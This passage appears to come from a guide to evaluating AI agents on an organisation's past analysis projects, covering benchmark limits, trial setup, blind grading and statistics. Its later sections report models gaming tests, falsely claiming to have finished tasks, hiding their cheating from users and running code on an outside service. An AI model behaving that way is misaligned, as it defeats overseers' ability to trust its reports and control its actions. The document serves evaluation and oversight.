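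The smaller tests have similar limits. On NanoGPT, the best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it cuts training time by that much. A model that matched it would be very good at speeding up a small training run, but OpenAI cautions that this would not show that it could design and operate the largest runs. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and did not reliably plan the whole process.

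*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an article in The Decoder, describes work closer to real research. Given a brief prompt, Sol found training configurations, selected GPUs and ran the script that gave Luna its final training. An OpenAI employee later qualified the story. An agent that carries out a run like this saves researchers time, but it doesn't have to invent the training method.

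A score can also be unusable if the model cheats. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a person would need. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. Excluding those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

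That seems the right way to treat MLE-bench too. In 2024, the best agent won medals in 17% of the competitions, which was some evidence that a laboratory's models could not yet do this work alone. A laboratory can use a test to rule out an ability only while models still fail it, and models now pass most of MLE-bench. A high medal rate is a reason to run harder tests and to measure how much agents speed up the laboratory's own researchers.

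### Setting up a trial on past projects

An organisation can get more direct evidence by testing an agent on projects that its own staff have already done. Suppose the telephone company wants to know whether an agent could take over some of its analysts' work. Over the past two years, the analysts worked on 100 projects: 60 routine reports, 30 predictive models and 10 broad requests, such as finding out why complaints are rising.

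It should draw 20 projects at random in the same proportions, with 12 reports, 6 models and 2 broad requests. If managers chose the projects, they would probably remember the tidy ones that ended well. The draw should also include abandoned projects, because an analyst may have correctly found that the data could not answer the question, and an agent that confidently builds a model from that data has done the job badly.

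For each project, the agent should get the request as it first arrived, even if that was a two-line email, rather than the problem statement in the final report, which is usually much clearer and may have taken the analyst weeks to work out. Someone who knows the project can play the client and answer the agent's questions, but they should use only what the client knew at the time and volunteer nothing.

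The data should come from backups made at the time of the request, because a fresh export could contain fields that staff filled in later, like the telephone company's cancellation codes. The company also has to remove the analyst's cleaned tables, code and slides from every folder the agent can reach. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend isolating agents from the correct answers and clearing all leftover data between tasks. They cite KernelBench, a programming test that left correct answers in the GPU's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

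Before the trial, the company should run two or three projects from outside the 20 to find faults in the setup. Zhu and colleagues advise looking closely at odd results. If the agent fails an easy project, it may lack a file or a permission. If it succeeds only on the hardest one, it may have found the old answer.

The company then sets the model, scaffold, deadline, spending limit and number of attempts, and doesn't change them until all 20 projects are done. The agent should normally get one attempt at each project. Grading the best of five attempts would be reasonable only if staff will also have time to compare five versions in ordinary use. A run that crashes or exceeds the budget counts as a failure.

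### Grading without knowing who did the work

Reviewers should grade the agent's report and the analyst's original report on the same project, in the same format and without names. The reviewers should not have worked on that project, because they would recognise the original. It also helps to ask them afterwards which report they think came from the agent. If they are right much more than half the time, their opinion of AI may have affected the grades.

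The company needs to write down what counts as a success before anyone sees the results. A sensible standard is that the client could use the report after no more than two hours of correction. Two reviewers grade each report independently, and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers judge the report against the request and the data, since the analyst's old answer may be wrong. If the company wants a language model to help with grading, Zhu and colleagues recommend first testing how accurate and consistent its grades are and how well they agree with people's.

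Impossible tasks need especially careful grading. In τ-bench, one of the benchmarks Zhu and colleagues examined, agents handle airline customers' requests, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. When a project is abandoned, reviewers should therefore pass a report that explains why the data can't answer the question, but not an empty one.

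After grading, an analyst corrects each of the agent's reports until the client could use it, or redoes the project if that is quicker, and records the hours. The company should also count the time staff spent briefing the agent, answering its questions and checking its work.

### What 20 projects can show

Suppose the agent succeeds on 14 of the 20 projects, or 70%. Another 20 projects would probably have given a different figure. For a success rate *p* on *n* projects, a standard 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, runs between

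(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 14 out of 20, this gives about 48% to 85%, so the agent might fail at slightly more than half of such projects or at only one in seven. With 56 successes in 80 projects, also 70%, the interval would be 59% to 79%, which is only about half as wide despite four times as many projects. Running the agent again on the same 20 projects would narrow the interval much less, for the same reason that extra seeds do little to reduce the sampling error on MLE-bench.

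The interval also applies only if future projects resemble past ones. If the company starts asking for more predictive models, the overall rate will change even if the agent doesn't. Suppose the 14 successes were 11 of the 12 routine reports and 3 of the 6 models, with none from the two broad requests. Starting with the reports would then make sense, but the interval for 11 out of 12 is still about 65% to 99%, so the company should keep checking them.

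The important comparison is with the analysts' own results. If 17 of their 20 original reports pass, they look better than the agent. But suppose both succeeded on 13 projects, only the analysts on four, and only the agent on one. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 38% of the time, so the trial would not show that the analysts are better.

Whether the agent saves time depends on more than its success rate. Let *h* be the hours an analyst needs for a project, *c* the hours to correct a successful report, and *s* the hours to brief the agent and check its work. If the analyst has to redo every failed project, the agent saves time when

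*s* < *p*(*h* − *c*)

If *h* is 30 and *c* is 1, a success rate of 70% leaves 20.3 hours for briefing and checking. The table shows the average hours of staff time per project if briefing takes two hours:

| True success rate | Checking takes 3 hours | Checking takes 15 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 21 | 33 |
| 70% | 15 | 27 |
| 85% | 10 | 22 |

If a reviewer can check a report in three hours, the agent saves at least nine of the analyst's 30 hours across the whole interval, so the company doesn't need a larger trial to know that it saves time. If checking means repeating much of the analysis, the agent could save eight hours or waste three. Trying the agent on more projects would then be worth the effort, and so would making the reports easier to check. Both columns assume that the reviewer catches every failure, and one wrong report that reaches a manager could do more harm than all the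 saved hours are worth.

### Failures that should stop a trial

Some failures are too serious to average with successes. The company should stop the trial if the agent

- deletes or changes data that nobody asked it to change;
- gets around an access restriction, or sends data somewhere it has no permission to send them;
- reports tests it did not run or results it did not get;
- hides from the user that it broke a rule.

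All of these have some basis in tests of recent models. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. OpenAI reports that the model often played down or omitted its cheating in its summaries for users, although it called the same methods cheating in its reasoning. In a separate security test with an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off an alert. Reviewers therefore have to check the agent's logs and files as well as its final report.

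Newer models may do these things less often. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags. A trial of 20 projects is far too small to measure such rates. If an agent did something destructive in one project in a thousand, the company would have a 98% chance of seeing no destructive behaviour in its trial. Even at a true rate of 13%, about 6% of such trials would show none, so seeing none could not rule out that rate at the usual 95% level.

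For this reason, the agent should work on copies of the data, without access to live systems or the open internet unless the project requires it. The company should keep those limits after a successful trial. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside the user's instructions and can pause its work, but warns that the monitor may miss some of these actions or react only after the harm has happened.

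If the trial stops, the company should find out whether the cause was the model, the scaffold or a permission it should not have granted. After fixing the problem, it should start again with projects it has not yet used, because a setup repaired to pass 20 known projects may still fail on a new one.
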